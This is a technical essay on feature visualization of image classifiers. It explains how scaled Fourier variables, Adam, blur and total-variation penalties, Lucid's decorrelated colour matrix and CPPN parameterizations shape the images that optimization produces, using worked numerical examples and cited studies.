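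In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) trained a linear model to predict brain activity, measured by functional MRI, from the activations of the classifier Inception V3. They then optimized images to maximize the predicted response of a brain region, using 2,500 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 and transformations close to those of 2017. Two volunteers viewed the images in a scanner. In each volunteer, four of the five target regions responded more strongly to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one volunteer and in one region for the other. This supports the procedure as a whole, but the experiment did not include images optimized on pixels for comparison. The study used decorrelated colours only for images that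 target a single voxel, the smallest unit of a brain scan.

Shinkle and Lescroart write that working in the Fourier domain favours smooth patterns, but their description of the method includes no factor that decreases as frequency rises. Without one, Adam moves the coefficients of coarse and fine waves by similar amounts. That can help coarse waves whose gradients are weak, but it does not give the steps a 1/f spectrum.

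The missing factor matters even more in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), which visualizes three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a set of patches. The algorithm starts from random Fourier coefficients and runs for 1,000 steps with random shifts, scaling and rotation. The ladybug images have red and black spots in all four networks. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that the Fourier representation inherently suppresses fine artifacts. However, their published algorithm uses an unscaled inverse transform and plain gradient ascent, which together take the same steps as gradient ascent on pixels once the learning rate is adjusted. If their code matches the algorithm, any reduction in noise comes from the random transformations rather than the Fourier variables.

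## Why rescaling the gradient removes fine noise without a penalty

Little of the fine noise that dominates ascent on pixels appears in the scaled Fourier basis, even though the basis can still represent it and it would still produce a high activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues considered two explanations. The preconditioner may only speed up the search, in which case ascent on pixels would reach the same image if it ran long enough. Or it may act as a regularizer, changing which maximum the search reaches. They found it hard to tell which explanation was right.

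Both can happen, depending on the shape of the objective. In the examples below, the image consists of only two waves. The coarse wave has frequency 1 and strength a₁, and the fine wave has frequency 100 and strength a₂. Both strengths start at zero unless stated otherwise.

### A fine wave that arrives late

Suppose that the two waves raise the activation independently, and that the gradient for each is 1 − 0.01a. The activation peaks when both strengths are 100. With a step size of 1, ascent on pixels repeats

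a ← a + (1 − 0.01a),

which gives each wave a strength of 100(1 − 0.99^t) after t steps. After 100 steps both stand at about 63.

The scaled Fourier basis multiplies the variable for each wave by a factor that falls as 1/k, where k is the frequency, so plain ascent multiplies the gradient by 1/k². The coarse wave still reaches 63 after 100 steps. The fine wave moves at a ten-thousandth of its former speed, so it reaches only 0.01 and would need about a million steps to reach 63. The image therefore looks clean after any realistic number of steps, although the image that maximizes the objective contains as much fine detail as before. A gradient 10,000 times stronger for the fine wave would offset this slowdown, and the two waves would at first grow equally fast. Visualizations of a vision transformer do still contain an excess of high frequencies.

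An explicit penalty works differently. Subtracting ½ · 0.01 · k²a² from the objective for each wave changes the gradient to

1 − 0.01a − 0.01k²a,

which is zero at a = 100/(1 + k²). The coarse wave now peaks at 50 and the fine one at 0.01. After 100 steps the preconditioned fine wave also has a strength of 0.01, but it is still growing towards 100, whereas the penalty holds it at 0.01 for good. The penalty also costs the coarse wave half its strength.

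In this example the activation rises more slowly with the preconditioner. Each wave contributes a − 0.005a² to the activation, up to a maximum of 50, so after 100 steps ascent on pixels has reached 87 out of 100 and preconditioned ascent only 43. A preconditioner speeds up the search when the objective curves more sharply along fine waves than along coarse ones. Suppose the gradient for the fine wave is instead 100(1 − a), so its peak is at a = 1. A step size of 1 now overshoots, because ascent on pixels is stable only with steps below 0.02. At a step size of 0.01, the fine wave reaches its peak in one step, but the coarse wave needs about 10,000 steps to reach 63. With the preconditioner, a step size of 1 is stable again, and both waves cover 63 percent of the distance to their peaks in 100 steps. Olah and colleagues saw their images develop faster in the decorrelated space, which suggests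 that real objectives have some of this uneven curvature.

### When many images do equally well

Now suppose that the unit responds only to the sum of the two waves, and that its activation is highest when the sum is 1:

J = −½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)².

Every pair of strengths that adds up to 1 is a maximum. The gradient is 1 − a₁ − a₂ for both waves, so gradient ascent on pixels, starting from zero, raises them equally and converges to (0.5, 0.5). With the 1/k² preconditioner, each step adds 10,000 times as much to the coarse wave as to the fine one, and the search converges to about (0.9999, 0.0001). The preconditioner therefore determines which of the equally good images the search reaches, and further steps don't change the result because the gradient there is zero.

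Researchers who study network training call this implicit bias, the tendency of an optimizer to end at a particular solution when the objective has many. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies linear models with more weights than data points, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. It shows that gradient descent on squared error converges to the solution closest to its starting point, whatever the step size, as long as it converges to a solution. Every gradient is a combination of the data vectors, so the search cannot leave the space that these vectors span from its starting point, and only one perfect solution lies in that space. In the example, the gradient always points along (1, 1), and a line from zero in that direction meets the line a₁ + a₂ = 1 at (0.5, 0.5).

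The result also holds for other quadratic measures of distance. With a preconditioner P, the search ends at the solution closest to the start when P⁻¹ weights the squared differences. For P = 1/k² and a start at zero, it therefore minimizes

Σ k²a² = a₁² + 10,000a₂²

among all the solutions. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, give the endpoint as a formula, PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y, where X contains the data and y the targets. Setting X = (1, 1), y = 1 and P to a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1/10,000 gives (0.9999, 0.0001) again.

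Apart from a constant factor, Σ k²a² is the penalty of the first example. Among images with equal activation, preconditioned ascent from zero reaches the one with the lowest penalty, but it never reduces activation to lower the penalty further. In this sense, a preconditioner can regularize without changing the objective.

The theorem measures distance from the starting image, so fine noise already in that image can survive. In the example, a₁ − 10,000a₂ stays constant throughout preconditioned ascent. A start at (0, 0.3) therefore leads to about (0.69993, 0.30007), which keeps all of the initial fine wave. Ascent on pixels from the same start leads to (0.35, 0.65). The preconditioner only keeps the search from adding fine noise, whereas an explicit penalty would make the fine wave fade whatever its initial size. The scaled Fourier basis also starts with very little fine noise, which helps.

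It is uncertain how far this carries over to real networks. A classifier is not linear in its input, so the theorem can describe the search only approximately and over short distances. But GoogLeNet reduces the 150,528 numbers in a colour image to 1,000 class scores, so many changes to an image hardly affect a given unit.

The choice also has a drawback. The unit in the example responds equally to both waves, but the preconditioned image shows almost only the coarse one, so a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit ignores fine detail. Amari and colleagues found something related in regression, where the preconditioner that best predicts new data depends on how the true signal aligns with the features. Similarly, favouring coarse waves is helpful if the unit mostly detects coarse patterns in photographs, but misleading if it detects fine texture.

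### Separate peaks with different basins

A preconditioner can also make a lasting choice between isolated maxima. Suppose that the unit responds to either wave alone but less to a mixture, with the gradients

a₁(1 − a₁² − 2a₂²) for the coarse wave, and

a₂(1 − a₂² − 2a₁²) for the fine one.

If both strengths are positive at the start, the search ends at one of two equally high peaks, (1, 0) or (0, 1). Under gradient ascent on pixels, whichever wave starts stronger suppresses the other, so a start at (0.01, 0.02) leads to the fine peak, (0, 1). With the preconditioner, the same start leads to the coarse peak, because the coarse wave grows to nearly 1 before the fine wave has noticeably changed, and the fine wave then has a negative gradient and shrinks.

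The preconditioner moves the boundary between the two basins of attraction from the line a₁ = a₂, where it lies on pixels, to roughly a₂ = 0.58. The new boundary barely depends on a₁, as long as the coarse wave is not exactly zero, and almost every faint starting image is below it. Both peaks exist in either set of variables, and once the search has settled on one, running it longer does not move it to the other.

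### Adam on pixels and on Fourier coefficients

The examples so far use plain gradient ascent, but Olah and colleagues used Adam, which divides the average gradient for each variable by that gradient's typical recent size. If the averages cover only the current step, the result is g/|g|, the sign of the gradient, so every variable moves up or down by exactly the learning rate η. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that this is steepest descent under the L∞ norm, which measures a step by its largest entry. Intuitively, if no pixel may change by more than η, the activation rises fastest when every pixel changes by the full η.

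Normal Adam averages over past steps, so it matches sign descent only approximately. According to *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the optimizer, η roughly bounds each variable's step, and multiplying all gradients by a constant has no effect. In *Flavors of Margin* (2024), two-layer networks trained on a pair of handwritten digits at first behaved much the same under default Adam as under sign descent.

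Taking the sign of the pixel gradient tends to favour fine detail. Suppose the gradient along a row of pixels is 4, −2, 4, −2, and so on. It consists of a coarse part, which is 1 everywhere, and a fine part that alternates between 3 and −3. The signs are 1, −1, 1, −1, which average to zero, so the step has no coarse part. Taking the sign also adds fine detail to a smooth gradient. For example, a cosine wave becomes a square wave, which has 19 percent of its power at higher frequencies than the original. This fits the comparison in *Feature Visualization*, where the L∞ direction contains more fine detail than the ordinary gradient.

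Fine noise slows down the coarse part of the gradient even when it cancels out over many steps, because Adam divides both by the same number. Suppose the coarse part of a pixel's gradient is always 1, and random shifts of the image make the fine part 3 in half of the steps and −3 in the others. The average gradient is 1, but the gradient's root-mean-square size is √10, or about 3.2, so Adam moves the pixel by only about a third of η per step.

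In Fourier variables, Adam uses separate divisors for each wave. A coarse coefficient with a steady gradient therefore moves by η, however large the gradients of the fine waves are. The program then multiplies this change by s(f), which falls as 1/f. The table compares how far a wave with gradient g moves in one step, in the idealized case where Adam takes the sign of each gradient.

| Variables | Optimizer | Change in the wave |
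|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Plain ascent | ηg |
| Pixels | Adam | Depends on all the other waves |
| Unscaled Fourier coefficients | Adam | About η, at every frequency |
| Scaled Fourier coefficients | Plain ascent | ηs²g |
| Scaled Fourier coefficients | Adam | About ηs |

Only the method in the last row guarantees steps that fall as 1/f whatever the spectrum of the gradient. In a 224-pixel image, if the gradient is equally strong for stripes two pixels wide and for the coarsest wave, plain ascent moves the stripes 0.00008 times as far as the wave. If the gradient is 1,000 times stronger for the stripes, it moves them 0.08 times as far. Under Adam, the ratio is about 0.009 in both cases.

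Adam also weakens the preconditioner's effect in the two-wave examples. In the first, with a learning rate of 1, the coarse wave reaches its peak of 100 in 100 steps, by which time the fine wave has reached 1. The fine wave needs 10,000 steps in all, rather than millions. In the second, the search settles at about (0.99, 0.01) if the steps shrink near the end.

These figures assume that the gradient keeps its direction. *Adam* notes that steps shrink when the gradient is mostly noise, which matters when the program shifts the image randomly before each step. If an artifact is tied to the network's grid, a one-pixel shift reverses the gradient for a checkerboard or for stripes that repeat every two pixels. For a wave 224 pixels long, even a 16-pixel shift is only 7 percent of a cycle, so the gradient mostly keeps its direction. Over 2,560 steps, a variable with a steady gradient can move by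 2,560η, whereas one whose gradient flips at random typically drifts by about √2560 · η, or 51η. The random shifts therefore suppress this kind of noise by a further factor of about 50.

There is another reason to combine Adam with waves. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) relates the performance of sign descent to how closely the directions of strong curvature align with the variables. For a direction of length 1, it measures alignment by adding the absolute values of the entries and squaring the total. The result is 1 if the direction coincides with a single variable, and at most d, the number of variables. Sign descent does better when this number is low. A wave written in pixels scores about 0.81d, close to the worst case, while the same wave written in Fourier coefficients scores about 1.

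For a channel objective, Fourier waves are the directions of curvature at the start of optimization. If we ignore borders and strides, shifting the image shifts the channel's activations without changing their sum. On a uniform grey image, the second derivative with respect to two pixels therefore depends only on the displacement between them, so the matrix of these derivatives has the Fourier waves as its eigenvectors. This no longer holds exactly once the image contains a pattern.

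Adam's endpoint is harder to characterize than that of plain ascent. Gunasekar and colleagues found that the rule about the closest solution fails for steepest descent under general norms, and that the endpoint of AdaGrad, an older optimizer that also gives each variable its own step size, can depend on the starting point and the step size. Several later results concern a classifier's margin, which is how far the score of the least certain training example falls on the correct side, relative to the size of the weights. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam with a learning rate that shrinks to zero steers a linear classifier to the largest margin when the weights are measured by the L∞ norm. Gradient descent finds the largest margin under the Euclidean norm.

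Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, showed that Adam with a constant learning rate has no such fixed preference on linear networks with more than two layers. The divisors converge to values that depend on the path, so the starting point can affect the final direction. *Feature Visualization* also used a constant rate. These theorems are about weights rather than images, but they give reason to expect that Adam selects among images, and little basis for predicting which one.

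### Why explicit penalties also weaken edges

*Feature Visualization* describes blurring the image at every step as equivalent to a penalty on each Fourier component that depends on its frequency. A little algebra turns the earlier update for a wave that keeps a fraction b of its strength at each blur, a ← b(a + ηg), into

a ← a + bη(g − λa), with λ = (1 − b)/(bη).

This is a step of gradient ascent on the objective minus ½λa². With the gradients of the first example, a fine wave with b = 0.5 ends at a strength of about 1 and a coarse wave with b = 0.99 ends at about 50, whereas both would reach 100 without the penalty. Because λ is inversely proportional to the learning rate η, halving η doubles the penalty. Tuning the learning rate while blurring therefore also changes the objective.

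A total-variation penalty adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Along a row of 224 pixels, a single edge with contrast h adds h to the penalty, while stripes of the same contrast that alternate at every pixel add 223h. The penalty therefore suppresses noise much more strongly than a lone edge, but it still reduces the edge's contrast. If the objective's gradient with respect to contrast is 1 − 0.01h, a penalty weight of 0.25 lowers the best contrast from 100 to 75, and a weight of 1 or more removes the edge. Unlike a penalty on squared differences, total variation is the same for a gradual ramp and a sharp step of the same height, so penalizing it reduces contrast without directly favouring blur.

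A preconditioner doesn't change which contrast is best, and Adam suits edges well in the scaled Fourier basis. A pattern of broad dark and light bands with sharp boundaries contains waves whose magnitudes fall with frequency k as 1/k. Adam's step sizes also fall as 1/k, so all these waves can reach their proper strength after about the same number of steps, provided that the gradient consistently pushes each of them in the right direction. A single bright pixel, by contrast, has equal magnitudes at all frequencies, so its finest horizontal waves take 112 times as many steps as its coarsest. With plain gradient ascent, if the gradient is equally strong for every wave in the bands, the step sizes fall as 1/k², and the edges first appear as soft ramps.

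The closest measured comparison comes from the reconstruction of 3D shapes from images. In *Large Steps in Inverse Rendering of Geometry*, Nicolet, Jacobson and Jakob (2021) deform a mesh, usually starting from a sphere, until its renderings match the given pictures. The gradient is strongest at the few points on the shape's outline, and following it directly tangles the mesh. The usual remedy is a smoothness penalty with a weight λ, like the one in the first example. They instead rescale the gradient with the preconditioner (I + λL)⁻², where L is a matrix that amplifies fine variations in the mesh. This corresponds to a change of variables with the matrix (I + λL)⁻¹, which is squared for the same reason as in the Fourier basis. They write that this biases the steps towards smooth solutions "without requiring the final solution to be smooth".

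In one test, they enlarged a sphere to match a single picture of a bigger one. The preconditioned search converged to a well-formed sphere within a few hundred steps. With the penalty, the search stalled at a compromise between matching the picture and keeping the shape smooth, and at the highest penalty weight the picture had little effect on the result. In another test, they reconstructed a rabbit from between 1 and 49 viewpoints and measured the distance to the true shape. The preconditioned result was two to three times closer than the penalized one with 4, 9 and 16 viewpoints, but the penalized result was closer with 2, 25 and 49. Except in the two-viewpoint case, preconditioning had the greatest advantage where the pictures left much of the shape undetermined.

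This evidence supports the mechanism but does not show its effect in feature visualization, which has no true image to compare against. Nicolet and colleagues also found that standard Adam made their meshes less smooth, because it gives each coordinate of each point its own divisor. They fixed this by using one divisor for the whole mesh. The scaled Fourier basis avoids the problem differently, because Adam then has a separate divisor for each wave rather than each point.

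### How to tell a delay from a choice

In *Feature Visualization*, gradient descent was still improving after very long runs, which suggests that the preconditioner only reaches the same image faster. But the preconditioner also seemed to reduce fine patterns even without other regularizers, which suggests that it leads to a different image.

The first two-wave example reproduces both observations with only one maximum. Under plain preconditioned ascent, the activation is 43 after 100 steps, 51 after 10,000, 59 after 100,000 and 93 after a million. After 10,000 steps the image still looks clean because the fine wave is only 1 percent as strong as the coarse one. The two will eventually be equally strong. Cleaner images are therefore not evidence that the preconditioner has led the search to a different maximum. Nor does slow improvement count as evidence against a different maximum, because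 the search may be climbing slowly within a basin it will never leave.

Switching from Fourier to pixel variables partway through a run would distinguish the explanations. An experimenter would optimize an image in the scaled Fourier basis, without random transformations, until the activation had almost stopped rising, then convert the image to pixels and continue with small steps of plain gradient ascent on the same objective. If the clean image was only a stage on the way to a noisy one, fine noise should grow quickly and the activation should rise with it. In the first example, 100 steps on pixels increase the fine wave from 0.01 to 63. If the preconditioner had determined which maximum the run reached, the image should stay clean, as it does in the other two examples.

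Adding a little fine noise before the switch would also distinguish the two kinds of choice. The noise should fade if the search is at an isolated peak, but part of it should remain if the image is one of a continuum of equally good images. The experimenter would have to keep pixels away from pure black and white, where the sigmoid makes the gradient vanish and a stalled search can look like a maximum.

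*Feature Visualization* reports no such switch, and its standard run of 2,560 steps is too short to settle the matter. Adam moves the finest horizontal stripes of a 224-pixel image about 112 times more slowly than the coarsest wave, so the stripes would need roughly 287,000 steps to move as far as the coarsest wave can in a standard run.

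## Decorrelated colour

The scaled Fourier basis separates coarse from fine detail, but it leaves red, green and blue correlated. Lucid removes most of this correlation with a fixed 3×3 matrix that turns three uncorrelated colour variables into red, green and blue.

### One matrix for every wave

The earlier proof that different waves are uncorrelated extends to pairs of channels. Suppose that the expected product of a red pixel r and a green pixel g depends only on the distance d between them:

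E[r(a) g(a+d)] = D(d).

The red coefficient of one wave is then uncorrelated with the green coefficient of every other wave. For the same wave k, however, the sum over positions does not cancel, which leaves

E[R(k) G(k)*] = N Σ D(d) e^(2πikd/N).

In photographs, the three colour coefficients of each Fourier wave are generally correlated. Their 3×3 covariance matrix can vary with frequency, so complete whitening could require a different colour matrix at each frequency. A single matrix is enough if the covariance matrices differ only by a scale factor.

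Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998), in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images*, found that this is nearly true of foliage. They photographed 12 scenes in Maryland and Queensland at 43 wavelengths each, calculated the cone responses at every pixel, and looked for the principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. For single pixels, these are the brightness axis and two colour contrasts described earlier. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels, with 27 numbers each, nearly every axis was a spatial pattern in just one of these three, though the axes could have mixed them in any way. The variances of the two colour contrasts fell with frequency at the same rate. The variance of brightness fell more steeply, which Ruderman and colleagues suspect was due to their optics.

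### Lucid's colour matrix

*Feature Visualization* takes its colour correlations from the classifier's training set, which for GoogLeNet is the photograph collection ImageNet. The code of visual contains the resulting matrix M, which gives

R = 0.26 z₁ + 0.09 z₂ + 0.02 z₃

G = 0.27 z₁ + 0.00 z₂ − 0.05 z₃

B = 0.27 z₁ − 0.09 z₂ + 0.03 z₃.

Each column of M is the colour that one variable adds. Raising z₁ brightens all three channels about equally. Raising z₂ adds red and removes blue. Raising z₃ shifts the colour towards magenta by removing green and adding a little red and blue.

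If the variables are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the covariance matrix of red, green and blue is MMᵀ:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.0761 | 0.0692 | 0.0627 |
| Green | 0.0692 | 0.0754 | 0.0714 |
| Blue | 0.0627 | 0.0714 | 0.0819 |

Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations of its two channels gives correlations of about 0.91 between red and green, 0.91 between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue. The squared lengths of the columns of M are 0.2134, 0.0162 and 0.0038, so brightness accounts for about 91 percent of the variance, red against blue for 7 percent, and green against magenta for 2 percent.

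Before using M, the program divides it by the length of its longest column, about 0.46. This changes the contrast and the effective learning rate, but not the proportions between colours. The sigmoid is a more serious complication, because the covariances describe final pixel values but M is applied before the sigmoid. Near mid-grey, the sigmoid has the same slope in all three channels, so it preserves the proportions, but it changes them in strongly coloured pixels.

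### How a red gradient becomes a grey step

Suppose that the activation rises with the red value of a pixel and does not depend on green or blue, so that the gradient is (1, 0, 0). Plain gradient ascent on z multiplies it by MMᵀ, and with a learning rate of 1 the step is

(0.076, 0.069, 0.063).

This is nearly grey. The pixel becomes brighter and only slightly redder, because in photographs a pixel with more red usually has more green and blue as well.

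A gradient of the same length that points towards more red and less green, (0.71, −0.71, 0), gives the step

(0.0049, −0.0044, −0.0062),

which is about 13 times shorter. The largest change is in blue, on which the activation does not even depend. Both steps still go uphill.

Without the matrix, a gradient that is equally strong in all colour directions puts one third of its energy into brightness and two thirds into colour contrasts, which produces the rainbow speckle seen in images optimized on raw pixels. With the matrix, plain gradient ascent puts 99.4 percent of the energy into brightness, so the image is less colourful than a photograph. If Adam moves each variable by the same amount, 91 percent goes into brightness, the same share as in ImageNet.

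The colour scaling and the frequency scaling multiply. In a 224-pixel image, given equally strong gradients, plain gradient ascent changes two-pixel stripes of green and magenta about 700,000 times more slowly than the coarsest wave of brightness. With Adam, the stripes change about 840 times more slowly.

### Cholesky and other square roots

*Feature Visualization* describes decorrelating the colours with a Cholesky decomposition, which writes a covariance matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose. But M is not triangular. Alexander Chebykin pointed this out on Stack Overflow in 2020, in the thread *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, and noted that the matrix's name in Lucid's code refers to a singular value decomposition (SVD). A reply gives the likely method, which is to find the principal axes of the colour covariance and multiply each by the square root of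 its variance. The columns of M fit this, since they are perpendicular to within rounding error and appear in order of decreasing length. Chebykin also computed a covariance matrix from data and found it matched Lucid's up to a constant factor.

Both methods decorrelate the colours. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that infinitely many matrices whiten the same data and that they differ only by a rotation. Scaled principal axes, as in Lucid, pack as much of the variation as possible into the first few variables. The symmetric square root of the covariance matrix keeps the new variables as close as possible to the original red, green and blue. The Cholesky factor depends on the order of the channels. For Lucid's covariance, with red listed first, it is approximately

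R = 0.28 z₁

G = 0.25 z₁ + 0.11 z₂

B = 0.23 z₁ + 0.13 z₂ + 0.12 z₃.

Here z₃ changes only blue, but if the channels were listed in reverse, it would change only red.

Under plain gradient ascent the choice makes no difference. Replacing M with MQ, where Q is a rotation, gives the preconditioner

(MQ)(MQ)ᵀ = MQQᵀMᵀ = MMᵀ.

Nor does the choice affect the starting noise on average, because independent normal variables of equal variance have the same distribution after a rotation.

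The choice of basis does matter under Adam. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this to the squaring of each gradient entry, which gives a different result before and after a rotation. Only reordering the variables or flipping their signs leaves Adam's path unchanged, so reversing Lucid's z₃ to run from magenta to green would make no difference. The table shows the effect of other choices in the idealized case where Adam, with a learning rate of 1, moves each variable by the sign of its gradient. Steps are listed in the order red, green, blue.

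| Factor of the covariance matrix | Gradient towards more red | Gradient towards more red and less green |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid's scaled principal axes | (0.37, 0.22, 0.21) | (−0.15, −0.32, −0.33) |
| Cholesky | (0.28, 0.25, 0.23) | (0.28, 0.14, 0.10) |
| Symmetric square root | (0.45, 0.47, 0.47) | (−0.02, −0.20, −0.27) |

For the red gradient, Lucid's matrix gives a visibly reddish step, while the other two give nearly grey ones. For the red-against-green gradient, the Cholesky factor brightens the pixel, while Lucid's matrix darkens it and even lowers red. This happens because green has a slightly larger weight than red in its brightness column, so the gradient for z₁ is −0.01, and taking the sign turns that into a full step. In a real run, Adam's averaging would weaken the effect if such a small gradient kept changing sign.

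It is hard to tell how much this matters for finished images, because the closest measurements are of network training. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) applied random rotations to all the weights of a network at once. Training with Adam became 16 percent slower for the language model GPT-2 and 96 percent slower for a vision transformer, but hardly changed for the convolutional network ResNet-50. Another rotation, computed from the gradients, made GPT-2 train faster. These results show that the choice of axes can help or hurt, but they don't show how much it affects an image, because a colour matrix mixes only three variables at a time.

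### Opponent colours

Lucid's axes resemble the opponent colours of human vision, in which some nerve cells compare red with green and others compare blue with yellow. The axes that Ruderman and colleagues found in images of foliage match these pairs more closely. If L, M and S are the responses of the long-, middle- and short-wavelength cones, L+M−2S contrasts yellow with blue and L−M contrasts red with green. Ruderman and colleagues found nearly the same axes with and without taking logarithms of the cone responses.

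Lucid's contrasts are somewhat different. Its z₂ leaves green unchanged, so it runs from orange to blue rather than yellow to blue, and its z₃ sets green against magenta rather than red. Most of the difference comes from how the channels are correlated. In ImageNet, green is equally correlated with red and with blue, and the three variances are similar. A covariance matrix with this symmetry always has red minus blue as one of its axes, so the remaining contrast must set green against red and blue. The L and M cones, however, respond to largely overlapping ranges of wavelengths, so their signals are far more similar to each other than to those of the S cones, which makes L−M the axis with the least variance.

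The relative spreads also differ. In the foliage data, the standard deviations along brightness, yellow–blue and red–green are in the ratio 47 to 9.8 to 1. For Lucid's three axes, the ratio is 7.5 to 2.1 to 1. Whitening cone signals would therefore give brightness much more weight relative to the weakest contrast than Lucid does.

The resemblance to human vision is only weak evidence that these are the right axes for a classifier. Ruderman and colleagues repeated the calculation for light that fluctuates randomly at every wavelength and still got one brightness axis and two opponent contrasts. Part of the pattern therefore comes from the overlap between the cones' sensitivities. They also question why the axes should be perpendicular, and they do not propose that any stage of vision performs this decorrelation.

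### The cost for saturated colours

The matrix makes saturated colours slower to reach, even when a unit responds to them most strongly. Suppose the optimizer moves a mid-grey pixel to a corner of the colour cube by changing its red, green and blue values by equal amounts, up or down, before the sigmoid. If Adam changes all the variables at the same steady rate, the number of steps depends on the variable that must change most. Pure red, blue, yellow or cyan then takes about 3.5 times as many steps as white, and pure green or magenta about 7 times as many. If the variables were red, green and blue themselves, all these colours would take the same number of steps.

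A long enough run can still reach them. As noted earlier, long runs with Lucent's default parameterization produced oversaturated images. The effect lasts for units that several images activate equally well. If a unit responds only to the sum of a brightness pattern and an equally strong green–magenta pattern, plain gradient ascent from grey makes the brightness pattern 56 times as strong as the colour pattern. A viewer could easily conclude that colour is irrelevant to the unit. Likewise, if a unit responds equally to different hues, Lucid's matrix should produce orange and blue more readily than green and magenta.

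An experimenter can check for this by repeating the run without the matrix. Lucid and Lucent decorrelate colours by default, but the setting is separate from the one for the Fourier basis. Running all four combinations of the two settings, with the learning rate tuned for each, would also show how much of the improvement over pixels comes from colour.

ImageNet's colour statistics may also not suit the network under study. Ruderman and colleagues expected the type of scene to affect colour statistics much more than spatial ones, which suggests that the 1/f scaling carries over to new kinds of image better than the colour matrix does. *Classification of Diabetic Retinopathy Images Using Multi-Class Multiple-Instance Learning* (2017) reports that the colours of retinal photographs differ significantly from those of natural images and that the red channel is saturated. Lucid's matrix, however,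 gives red and green about the same variance and a correlation of 0.91. For a classifier trained on retinal photographs, it could suppress the contrasts that distinguish one image from another. In satellite images that show near-infrared light in place of red, vegetation is bright in that channel and dark in blue, so even the sign of a correlation can differ. Images with more than three bands need a larger matrix.

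The remedy is to measure the covariance on the classifier's own training images. *Feature visualisation* (2018), a blog post with code, computes new colour axes from the CIFAR-10 photographs but uses them at unit length. A matrix of unit-length axes, like an unscaled Fourier transform, has no effect under plain gradient ascent. Each axis must also be multiplied by the standard deviation of the data along it to favour the colour combinations common in the training images.

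## Images drawn by a small network: CPPNs

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small neural network that takes the coordinates (x, y) of a pixel and returns that pixel's colour. Running it once for every pixel draws the whole image, and optimizing the image means training the network's weights. Unlike scaled Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colours, a CPPN cannot represent every image.

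### From breeding to backpropagation

Kenneth Stanley introduced CPPNs in 2007 as a simplified model of how an embryo develops. In an embryo, chemical gradients mark each cell's position; a CPPN uses coordinates instead. Each node applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs. A Gaussian of x has the same value at x and −x, so a pattern built on it alone is mirror-symmetric, while a pattern built on a sine of x repeats.

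Stanley evolved these networks rather than training them by gradient descent. A person picked one or two parents from a screen of images, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the next generation by changing weights and adding nodes and connections. Mirror symmetry appeared within three generations in all 20 runs. One lineage led to a detailed spaceship, drawn by a network with only 38 connections.

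In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev and colleagues replaced the human judge with a feature-visualization objective. They fixed the architecture and trained only the weights. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every pixel as usual, then continues through the CPPN to its weights.

Evolution and gradient descent can produce very different networks that draw the same image. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a skull that visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved and trained a second CPPN to copy it. The copy was accurate, but the patterns in its hidden nodes were disorganized. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a butterfly, where the trained network's hidden patterns are asymmetric and full of fine detail. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026)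 notes that changing the weights of such a trained copy alters the image incoherently. The regularities of evolved CPPNs therefore do not automatically carry over to trained ones. The inner workings of a trained CPPN are also a poor guide to the unit it visualizes, even if the image is good.

### Lucid's CPPN, layer by layer

The CPPN that Mordvintsev and colleagues published for Lucid draws images of 224 by 224 pixels. Both coordinates run from −√3 to √3, which gives each a standard deviation of 1. Eight hidden layers follow, each of which computes 24 weighted sums. The activation function turns every sum u into two numbers,

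arctan(u)/0.67 and arctan(u)²/0.6,

so the next layer receives 48 inputs. If u is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, arctan(u) has a root-mean-square value of about 0.67 and its square one of about 0.6. Dividing by these constants brings both to 1. The starting weights of a layer with n inputs have a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the next sums again have a variance of about 1, and the signal neither fades nor explodes over eight layers. The squared half has equal values on both sides of the line where u = 0, much like the Gaussian in Stanley's networks.

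An output layer combines the last 48 numbers into three, and a sigmoid turns these into red, green and blue. This version has no colour matrix. The output weights start at zero, so the starting image is a uniform mid-grey, with no noise that could remain in the result.

All pixels share the same weights. Including the constant term in each sum, the network has 72 variables in the first hidden layer, 1,176 in each of the other seven and 147 in the output layer, or 8,451 in all. The image consists of 150,528 numbers, almost 18 times as many.

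The standard run maximizes one GoogLeNet channel with 512 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.005. It uses no penalty or random transformations, so any lack of fine noise must come from the CPPN and the optimizer.

A trained CPPN can draw its image at any resolution, because it accepts coordinates between the original pixels. Mordvintsev and colleagues redrew some of their images at 800 pixels. The larger images have smooth edges instead of visible pixels, but the classifier never evaluated them at that size. Every pattern is 3.6 times as wide as in the original, so the same unit might respond quite differently.

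### A preconditioner that changes as the image changes

Let g be the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixel values. Let J now stand for the matrix of derivatives of every pixel value with respect to every weight, rather than for the objective. As with a linear change of variables, a small step of plain gradient ascent on the weights w changes the image by approximately

x ← x + ηJJᵀg,

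with J in place of the fixed matrix A. The entry of JJᵀ for two pixels p and q is

Σ (∂x_p/∂w_i)(∂x_q/∂w_i), summed over all weights.

When the same weights strongly affect two pixels p and q, a gradient at p alone also changes q. In a CPPN, nearly every weight affects the whole image.

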